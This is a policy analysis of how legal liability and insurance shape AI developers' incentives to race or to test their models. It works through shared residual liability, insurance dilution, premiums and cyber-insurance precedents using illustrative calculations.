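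Evidence from other industries suggests that it matters whether a product endangers its own customers. Mark Mitchell and Michael Maloney found in 1989 that airlines' share prices fell after crashes that were the airline's fault but not after other crashes. Higher insurance premiums explained only part of the fall, so investors probably expected the airlines to lose passengers.

Car owners, by contrast, usually want their car to pass its emissions test, but other people breathe the fumes. Victor Bennett and colleagues studied millions of tests in New York State for *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (2013) and found that garages with more competitors nearby were more lenient. Trout likewise expects market forces to support liability when accidents hurt a company's customers, but to provide too little discipline when a catastrophe hurts outsiders.

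### Money, survival and the safer winner

People at AI developers have at least three reasons to hurry, and liability affects each of them differently. The first is money. Expected damages can offset the financial gain from hurrying if enough of the loss falls on the people who make the decision.

A company may also rush because it needs money to survive. A developer that will run out of cash unless it releases a model next month has little reason to worry about a lawsuit in three years, since it is already close to judgment-proof. Liability matters more to a company that expects to last, because a large award could put it out of business. Anthropic looks financially safe for now. By Mowshowitz's count, it had $131 billion on hand in October 2026, but it had also committed to spend roughly $800 billion on computing, which it can pay for only if it keeps growing.

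In its prospectus, as Mowshowitz summarizes it, Anthropic says it expects to lose to its rivals unless it achieves recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better versions of themselves. It also says it will not slow down alone. Companies list even unlikely risks in a prospectus, partly because investors can sue over a risk that was left out, so the warning about losing is weak evidence of how worried Anthropic's leaders are. The refusal to slow down alone is more informative because it describes a choice by the company.

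The third motive is the belief that the world will be safer if one's own lab wins. Suppose a founder thinks there is a 5% chance of catastrophe if her lab wins and a 10% chance if her only rival does, and that the two labs are equally likely to win. The overall risk is then 7.5%. Skipping some tests would raise her lab's risk to 6% but increase its chance of winning to 80%. By her estimates, the overall risk would fall to 6.8%, so skipping the tests seems responsible to her.

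If the rival's founder reasons the same way and also skips tests, the two labs are again equally likely to win. She now puts the risk at 6% if she wins and 11% if he does, or 8.5% overall, which is higher than before either of them skipped tests. He may believe the same with the names reversed.

A lab leader who believes that beating her rival would save lives leaves a $10 billion damages award out of her calculation unless it could bankrupt the lab and leave the field to that rival. Otherwise, she is comparing money with the lives she thinks she would save. In the race model, her belief is part of enmity, which is how much worse a developer considers a rival's win than its own. Damages can outweigh enmity up to a point, but they do not reduce it.

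Some people in the industry seem to think this way. Jacob Coxon, a former OpenAI researcher, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026 and wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports his argument that researchers see the dangers but carry on because they believe a competitor will move faster if they stop. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right about the danger. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%, and said Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for making superintelligence safe.

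Coxon had moved to Anthropic looking for more caution, according to The Brussels Times' *They're 'playing with our lives'* (2026). He left after four months, two months before any of his Anthropic stock would have vested, so it is hard to argue that he was promoting the company. He also still owned a stake in OpenAI, which his warning could only hurt. He told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners," but added that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up. His testimony is therefore good evidence of what his colleagues believe, but much weaker evidence that the race has already reduced safety effort at Anthropic. He also thought that fear of OpenAI and of China was sometimes excessive.

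Elon Musk, who runs xAI, has given a more fatalistic version. *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) quotes him saying that he dragged his feet on AI until he decided it was "happening whether I do it or not."

AI developers who would become billionaires by winning have a financial reason to believe that the world needs them to win. So8res (2026), in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, is unsure whether it can be right to build a dangerous technology because one expects to do it more safely than others. But So8res argues that anyone who does so has an even greater duty to change the circumstances that make it seem necessary. Developers who sincerely believe they are needed should therefore welcome a rule, including liability, that slows everyone equally. Those who oppose every such rule probably have other motives.

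### Slowing down alone and together

Developers sometimes accept delays. In July 2025 OpenAI postponed a publicly downloadable model, saying it needed more safety tests, and released it in August. In September 2026 it paused the training and evaluation of its top models, and Altman and Greg Brockman said the pause came "at a real competitive cost to OpenAI", according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). The pause shows that a leading developer can stop for a while without collapsing, but not how long it could stop.

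OpenAI also let Anthropic go public first. A private company doesn't have to watch a daily share price, so staying private may relieve some pressure to launch. But OpenAI already had plenty of cash, so it could have postponed a share offering for many reasons unrelated to safety.

In November OpenAI proposed that rivals slow down together. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wants each lab to adopt common limits based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, taken before the later stages of training. Labs would not cross a limit until they could monitor their models' behavior well enough. OpenAI published its own scores on a version of the measure where lower is better. The Rupture Brief reports scores of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.76 when models began solving open mathematical problems. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz,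 2026) quotes Pachocki as conceding that the figures would help competitors see where OpenAI stood, but he thought shared safety measures were more urgent.

Anthropic replied on 4 December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's scores and offered to work on shared measures, but warned that limiting perplexity has serious drawbacks. Each lab tests on its own private code, so nobody can compare the scores. Perplexity also doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage in which developers reward a model for good answers. The Rupture Brief gives Kaplan's example of two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1, which have almost the same perplexity but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's index of ability. If labs capped only perplexity, they would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks may be more dangerous.

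Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, estimates how much progress would continue under such a cap. Among models that anyone can download, ability at a fixed perplexity has grown about 52% as fast as ability at the frontier, with a plausible range of 35% to 75%. If the leading private models behave similarly, which Ivanov says is far from certain, a cap might at most halve the speed of progress.

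A limit that binds every lab would avoid the usual disadvantage of slowing down alone. But neither of OpenAI's essays names an outside body to check compliance, and a founder who suspects her rival of cheating has a strong reason to cheat first. Kaplan's post proposes independent evaluators inside the labs. Without checks, publishing scores could even make labs less careful. In the race model, teams take more risks when they know how close they are, although scores that nobody can compare may not tell them much.

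Fortune (2026) reports that Pachocki also favors binding rules for all the companies. A private deal could invite antitrust suits like the one from September, so binding rules would have a legal advantage. The possibility of antitrust liability gives companies a reason not to cooperate on safety.

### Making rivals pay for each other's disasters

Friedman wants to use liability to make rivals cooperate. If an AI developer caused a catastrophe and could not pay all the damages, the other leading developers would have to pay the rest. He calls this shared residual liability and bases it on American state funds through which insurers cover a bankrupt insurer's unpaid claims. Each developer's share would depend on how risky it was, which a formula might calculate from its computing power, model size and AI revenue.

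Suppose a developer worth $1 trillion causes $3 trillion of harm. It can pay only $1 trillion, so its three rivals must pay the other $2 trillion. If the formula assigns them 50%, 30% and 20% of that, they pay $1 trillion, $600 billion and $400 billion. If the chance of this catastrophe is 0.1%, the rival with the 30% share has an expected loss of $600 million. Getting the careless developer to halve the risk would reduce that loss by $300 million.

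Friedman suggests several ways developers could cooperate on safety. They could share tools that make models safer, which they now have little reason to give away. They could agree on safety practices and outside audits, with an explicit exemption from antitrust law. They could set up a joint insurer, as many large American law firms have done, and deny its best coverage to members with poor safety practices. Researchers at rival labs could probably judge a lab's tests much better than a court or an ordinary insurer.

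A developer might take more risks if its rivals will share the bill, which is a moral hazard. Friedman's main answer is that rivals would pay only after the responsible company had exhausted its own money. Under present law, a company in that position also has nothing more to lose, and the public bears the excess. He concedes that it may be unwise to bankrupt a developer that is close to a safety breakthrough, or whose staff and technology might go to a less careful buyer. For such cases, he considers having rivals start paying before the company runs out of money, with their payments treated as loans that it must repay.

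His formula has a weakness that seems harder to fix. It bases each developer's share on computing power, model size and revenue, which measure how big the developer is rather than how well it tests. A lab could therefore lower its share by shrinking, but doubling its safety effort would leave the share unchanged.

Shared liability also makes losing the race more expensive. In the race model with two liable teams, safety falls from 70% to 67% when the loser must pay damages worth a tenth of the prize after the winner causes a disaster, because each team becomes a little more desperate to win. This result is not a prediction about Friedman's plan, which relies on developers monitoring each other, because the model gives teams no way to do so. But it does mean that the monitoring has to work. Developers guard their methods closely, and each would prefer that the others pay for the inspections.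 Companies outside the scheme, including foreign ones, could keep racing. Friedman also accepts that the plan would do little if courts rarely held developers liable.

Even if this incentive worked between companies, individuals would still have to act on it. A co-founder with 1.3% of the rival's shares would receive about $4 million of the $300 million that the rival gains by making another lab safer. An engineer with the same fractional stake as the Anthropic engineer in the earlier table would receive less than $1,000.

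## How much insurance weakens the incentive, by comparison

If an insurer pays part of the damages a developer owes, the developer's shareholders lose less, so they have less reason to resist race pressure. How much less depends mostly on the size of the policy.

In the earlier comparison of one person's costs and gains, insurance reduces two parts of the cost of skipping a safety step. The company's liability policy reduces U, the shareholders' loss, and directors' and officers' insurance reduces J, the sum an executive pays personally. Neither policy affects R, the damage to a career.

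If D is the damages, C is what the insurer pays and V is the value of the company, then

*U = min(D − C, V)*

because shareholders cannot lose more than the company is worth. Insurance dilution is the percentage by which the insurer's payment reduces U. If an insurer pays $40 million of a $100 million judgment against a solvent company, the dilution is 40%. If the damages are far larger than the company, the dilution can be zero. A $5 trillion catastrophe would wipe out the shareholders of a $1.75 trillion company with or without $300 million of insurance, and the policy would only give the victims slightly more.

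Insurance that reduces a person's losses by 3% weakens the incentive more than owning 3% fewer shares would, because owning fewer shares also reduces their gains from a fast launch by 3%.

### What AI developers can buy

In October 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had secured up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks. According to Dey's Reuters summary, another source told the newspaper that the figure was significantly lower. The sources all agreed that the cover fell far short of the claims OpenAI might face. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (Allen, 2026) still put the limit at roughly $300 million in September 2026, which is less than 0.04% of OpenAI's latest valuation.

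Insurers have reasons to keep limits low. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds* explains that they worry about "nuclear verdicts", enormous damages awards against young technology companies. They also rely on most of their customers not making claims at the same time, but a flaw in one popular model could hurt thousands of customers at once. And they don't know what a typical claim costs. Allen's examples range from 812 Canadian dollars, for bad advice from Air Canada's chatbot, to $1.5 billion. The Geneva Association, an insurance think tank, judged in 2025 that generative AI failed three of nine standard tests of whether insurers can cover a risk.

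Many insurers are now excluding AI from their ordinary policies. More than 60 applied to add AI exclusions in 2026, and Allen reports that state regulators have approved over 80% of such requests. W. R. Berkley's exclusion applies to any "actual or alleged use" of AI, so an allegation that AI was involved could be enough for an insurer to refuse a claim. According to PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In*, Verisk's standard forms are the basis for roughly 82% of American property and casualty policies, so its optional exclusions could spread quickly. But Rosanes (2026), in *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered*, reports that most insurers' policies still don't mention AI, which leaves insurers and policyholders to argue about what they cover.

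A few specialists sell policies written for AI, with limits of only $25 million to $50 million per customer.

OpenAI has therefore considered setting aside some of its investors' money to pay claims, possibly in a captive insurer. A captive doesn't weaken the incentive unless it buys cover from outside insurers, because the shareholders still bear the loss. It might still help victims by keeping some money out of reach of the company's other creditors. *AI Data Centers Are on Track to Fuel 'Explosive' Growth* (Naik, 2026) reports that captives are growing fast around AI data centers, but the insurance it describes covers physical damage, which has little to do with what a model does.

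### Who paid for Anthropic's settlement

The largest known payout by an AI developer shows how little an insurer may contribute. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to authors who had sued over its use of pirated copies of their books. Dey reported that the company was partly using its own funds. In May 2026, EconoFact's *Can Companies Insure Against AI’s Growing Risks?* (2026) said it was still unclear how much. Anthropic later disclosed in its prospectus that insurance had not fully paid for the settlement, according to Sellers's *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (2026). Allen says the money came from Anthropic's balance sheet. Insurers may have paid some of it, but the amount isn't public.

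Anthropic is paying the settlement in installments, including $450 million in August 2026 (AllMind, *Anthropic IPO Preview*, 2026). The whole settlement is less than 0.1% of the company's value when it listed, and a co-founder with a 1.3% stake bears about $20 million of it. If insurers had paid $300 million of the settlement, that founder would have saved only about $4 million.

The case concerned how Anthropic obtained its training data, so it is evidence about who pays, not about whether paying makes a developer test its models more carefully.

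### A $10 billion loss with $300 million of cover

Suppose a developer worth $1.75 trillion could launch a model a month early by skipping some tests. The early launch would add 2% to the company's value. Skipping the tests would raise the chance of a $10 billion damages award by five percentage points. The company has $300 million of insurance, and its premium doesn't depend on how much it tests.

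The company's value is roughly Anthropic's at its listing, and the insurance limit is the one reported for OpenAI. The other figures are invented. The example assumes that the insurer pays the full $300 million, which may overstate the payout because earlier claims in the same year could have used up part of the limit.

If the award comes, insurance reduces the shareholders' loss from $10 billion to $9.7 billion, and each shareholder's loss falls by the same 3%. A founder with 1.3% of the company would lose about $126 million instead of $130 million. The founder's expected loss from skipping the tests is $6.5 million without insurance and $6.3 million with it, but the founder's share of the gain from launching early is $455 million, about 70 times as much.

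The founder's shares therefore favor skipping the tests whether or not the company is insured. The same is true of an engineer's shares.

Insurance can change the company's choice only if the gain from skipping the tests is between $485 million, the expected cost of skipping them with insurance, and $500 million, the expected cost without it. The company should run the tests even though it is insured if the gain is smaller, and would skip them even without insurance if it is larger. The $15 million gap is the added chance of the award (5%) multiplied by the cover ($300 million).

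The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Change to the example | Founder's expected cost, uninsured | Founder's expected cost, insured | Founder's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $6.5 million | $6.3 million | $455 million |
| The award is $1 billion | $650,000 | $455,000 | $455 million |
| The award is $100 billion | $65 million | $64.8 million | $455 million |
| The founder has a 50% chance of selling before the award | $3.3 million | $3.2 million | $455 million |
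| The company has $5 billion of cover | $6.5 million | $3.3 million | $455 million |
| Launching early adds 0.02% to the company's value | $6.5 million | $6.3 million | $4.6 million |

The result depends most on the value of launching early. A 2% gain is $35 billion for this company, but a month's delay may often cost far less. If the delay costs $350 million, as in the last row, the founder can expect to do better as a shareholder by running the tests, even with the insurance. The award would have to be about $700 billion to outweigh a gain of $35 billion. A 50% chance of selling early reduces the founder's expected cost much more than the insurance does.

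The tests could be worth running even though they cost the company $35 billion and prevent only $500 million of expected harm. A company that beats its rivals to a launch gains partly by taking customers from them, so part of its shareholders' gain is a loss to the rivals' shareholders. The benefit to everyone from having the model a month earlier could therefore be much smaller than $35 billion.

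### If a developer could insure everything

Dilution is small in this example only because the insurance policy is small. If the developer had $10 billion of cover at a fixed premium, U would fall to zero, and the founder would have only personal payments and career damage to worry about. In the version where delay costs $350 million, full cover would reverse the founder's incentive as a shareholder, from running the tests to skipping them.

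Allen wants a federal backstop for catastrophic AI losses, which could make larger policies available. It would be modeled on the program under which the US government shares insurers' losses from major terrorist attacks. He argues that companies will avoid useful AI if they can't insure it. If the backstop let a developer buy $8 billion of cover, the founder's expected cost of skipping the tests would fall by 80%, from $6.5 million to $1.3 million. Larger policies could therefore create a serious incentive problem that low limits now prevent, unless the government or the insurers made cover depend on careful testing. Allen also proposes a federal qualification scheme, which might set such conditions.

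Insurers may never be able to cover the largest risks. Damages of hundreds of billions of dollars could test the limits of what is insurable, according to *Insuring Emerging Risks from AI* (Weil, Pistillo and colleagues, 2024). The paper also suggests that insurers might come to cover liability for near misses. If they also paid the punitive damages that Weil wants courts to award in such cases, the incentive to invest in safety would be weaker. California doesn't allow insurers to pay punitive damages, so awards there would largely avoid this problem.

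### Where insurance matters more

For a small developer, even a modest policy can cover most of a claim. For example, a startup worth $40 million might face a $50 million judgment, which skipping some tests would make four percentage points more likely. Without insurance, the shareholders could lose the whole $40 million, so skipping the tests would cost them $1.6 million on average. At a fixed premium, a $25 million policy would reduce that cost to $1 million, and a $50 million policy would reduce it to zero. If the tests cost $1.2 million, the startup would run them only if it were uninsured.

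Companies that use AI but don't build it can also be heavily insured against their own mistakes. A clinic might face a $2 million claim because an AI tool misread a scan. If the clinic has a $5 million policy with a $50,000 deductible, the insurer pays 97.5% of the claim. If the policy excluded AI-related claims, the insurer would pay nothing, and the clinic's managers might check the tool's output much more carefully.

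Managers may not know whether their company's insurance covers a particular harm. Fenwick's *The End of ‘Silent AI’?* explains that cover often depends on how the plaintiff describes the harm. A claim about a software fault may fall under one policy and a claim about discrimination under another, and each policy may have its own exclusion. A manager who is unsure may take some extra care, though perhaps less than one who knows the company isn't covered.

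The clinic could pass some of this pressure on to the developer by choosing a safer model. But Allen notes that developers' contracts cap what developers owe their customers, so the customer bears most of a large loss. By contrast, Sellers reports that Anthropic's prospectus discloses uncapped indemnities, which are promises to cover other parties' losses, however large. If such a promise covered the clinic's claim, Anthropic would have more reason to make the tool safe and the clinic would have less reason to check its output.

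Insurance weakens the incentive most for executives who are sued personally. Suppose that after the $10 billion award, the founder with a 1.3% stake also settles a derivative suit for $20 million. The company's liability policy saves the founder $3.9 million in share value. Directors' and officers' insurance could cover the entire $20 million, as it covered all of the Meta directors' $190 million settlement.

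The difference between company and personal insurance is greater for Sam Altman. OpenAI's liability policy saves him almost nothing, because he owns almost no stock in the company. A policy that covers him personally could remove most of his financial risk.

Sellers reports that Anthropic's prospectus also mentions rising costs for directors' and officers' insurance. Higher premiums do little to restore the incentive as long as the company pays them. An AI exclusion in those policies would restore much more of it.

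### When a premium makes people careful

In most of these examples, the premium stays the same however carefully the company works. If the insurer charges more for careless work, managers see the cost in this year's premium, long before any lawsuit.

In the invented firm described earlier, the research lead gains $60,000 by skipping thorough tests, including a $40,000 bonus for saving the firm $2 million, and expects to lose $48,000. Suppose the firm buys $40 million of insurance. Light testing raises the chance of an accident by four percentage points, so an insurer that can see the testing charges $1.6 million more. Skipping the tests then saves the firm only $400,000.

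| | Lead's gain from skipping | Lead's expected loss | Lead's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| No insurance | $60,000 | $48,000 | Skip the tests |
| Insurance at a fixed premium | $60,000 | $36,800 | Skip the tests |
| Premium depends on testing, and the lead's bonus shrinks with the saving | $12,000 | $36,800 | Run the tests |
| Premium depends on testing, but the lead's bonus stays the same | $44,000 | $36,800 | Skip the tests |

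The insurance reduces the lead's expected loss in every case, because it reduces the loss on the lead's shares. In the third row, the premium more than offsets this, but only because the firm cuts the bonus from $40,000 to $8,000 in proportion to the smaller saving. If the finance department pays the extra premium from a general budget and nobody changes the bonus, the lead still skips the tests, because the premium doesn't affect anyone who decides how much testing to do.

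Premiums influence the largest developers much less. In the $10 billion example, an insurer offering a policy with a $300 million limit could justify charging at most about $15 million more if the developer skipped the tests, while launching early was worth $35 billion. With a low limit, insurance weakens the developer's incentive only slightly, but the insurer also has little financial influence over the company.

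### Trout's case for insurers

Trout compares the moral hazard a policy creates with what he calls the insurer's regulatory effect, the extra care a company takes because of the insurer's pricing, monitoring and other efforts to prevent losses. Insurance makes a company safer if the regulatory effect is larger.

Insurance can make a company more careful than it would be uninsured only if something was already making the company careless. If a solvent company already weighs all its risks correctly, an insurer that prices those risks perfectly only restores the incentive that its cover took away. But a company may be judgment-proof or expect a government bailout, its founders may be overconfident, or its managers may care too much about this year's profit. An insurer can correct some of these problems, and Trout finds several of them at the leading AI developers.

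If the startup worth $40 million has no insurance, skipping the tests costs its shareholders $1.6 million on average, although the expected harm is $2 million. An insurer covering up to $50 million would have to pay for the whole harm, so it would charge $2 million more if the startup skipped the tests. If the tests cost $1.8 million, the startup runs them only when it is insured. An insurer could also correct for a founder's overconfidence by basing the premium on its own estimate of the risk.

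Trout thinks insurers could help most with catastrophes that hurt outsiders. Besides adjusting premiums, an insurer can pay for safety research, lobby for stricter rules, and refuse claims from a grossly negligent customer. He accepts that insurers in other industries have often failed to do such things. Some have set premiums too low in order to win customers, and some have encouraged customers to avoid liability by complying only superficially or hiding information.

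To avoid this, Trout favors a law that would make a few leading developers insure against catastrophes with one specialized insurer, ideally a mutual owned by its customers. A developer could not switch to a less demanding competitor, which would remove the reason Baker and Griffith give for insurers rarely monitoring the boards they insure. The law would also forbid developers to use a captive insurer that covers only its owner. This makes sense, because such an insurer brings in no outsider with money at stake. Trout thinks a law requiring broad but shallow cover for routine accidents would work worse.

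A mutual insurer might be too lenient if all its members wanted easier terms, and if it were the only insurer, no competitor would show that its prices were wrong. Trout says his employer, which sells AI insurance, did not fund the research.

So far, insurers seem to influence companies that use AI more than those that build the leading models. Allen reports that the insurer Beazley asks customers how they govern their AI before covering them, and that Munich Re has done its own evaluation of a mortgage-screening tool that it insures. But he says most of the market is "regulating by withdrawal", because insurers are refusing to cover AI and not saying what would make it acceptable.

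Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* argues that even insurers' refusals to cover AI could help, by pushing the industry to develop clearer safety standards. That would only work if companies were unwilling to operate without insurance. A hospital might reject a tool that its insurer won't cover, but OpenAI has kept releasing models with far less insurance than it might need. *Why insurance companies should encourage solid AI risk management* argues more directly that insurers should demand good testing and monitoring, which would also reduce the claims they pay.

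### Doubts from cyber insurance

Both sides of this argument cite cyber insurance, which covers losses from hacking and data breaches. Allen says insurers' questions about customers' security became a standard checklist in the 2010s, when Congress had passed only narrow laws on the subject. In *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (2025), Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff think liability and insurance have improved cybersecurity too little for anyone to rely on them to make AI safe.

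One of their reasons for doubt comes from earlier research with Daniel Woods, based on interviews with lawyers, insurers and the specialists who investigate breaches. After a breach, a company's lawyers often take charge of the investigation to keep its findings out of court. Some tell the investigators not to write a report or recommend improvements. The insurer then learns little about what went wrong, and the company's own engineers may not learn much either. Fear of liability therefore suppresses the information that insurers need to make anyone safer.

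EconoFact also reports that insurers lacked reliable data on past breaches, and that old data soon became a poor guide because hackers changed their methods. Insurers needed technical experts, and often intrusive access to a customer's systems, to judge its security properly. Insurers' advice improved as they gathered more data, but EconoFact expects AI to be harder because it is more complex and changes faster.

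An insurer covering AI catastrophes would also have few past claims to learn from. It might go decades without a claim and still not know whether its customers were careful or lucky, whereas a cyber insurer sees many breaches a year and can find out which precautions failed.

An insurer could respond by covering only developers that agree to share their test results and report every serious incident, including those that harmed nobody. A startup that needs insurance to win customers would probably agree. Anthropic has more than enough cash to do without insurance, so unless the law required it to buy some, it could turn down a $300 million policy and keep its test results private.
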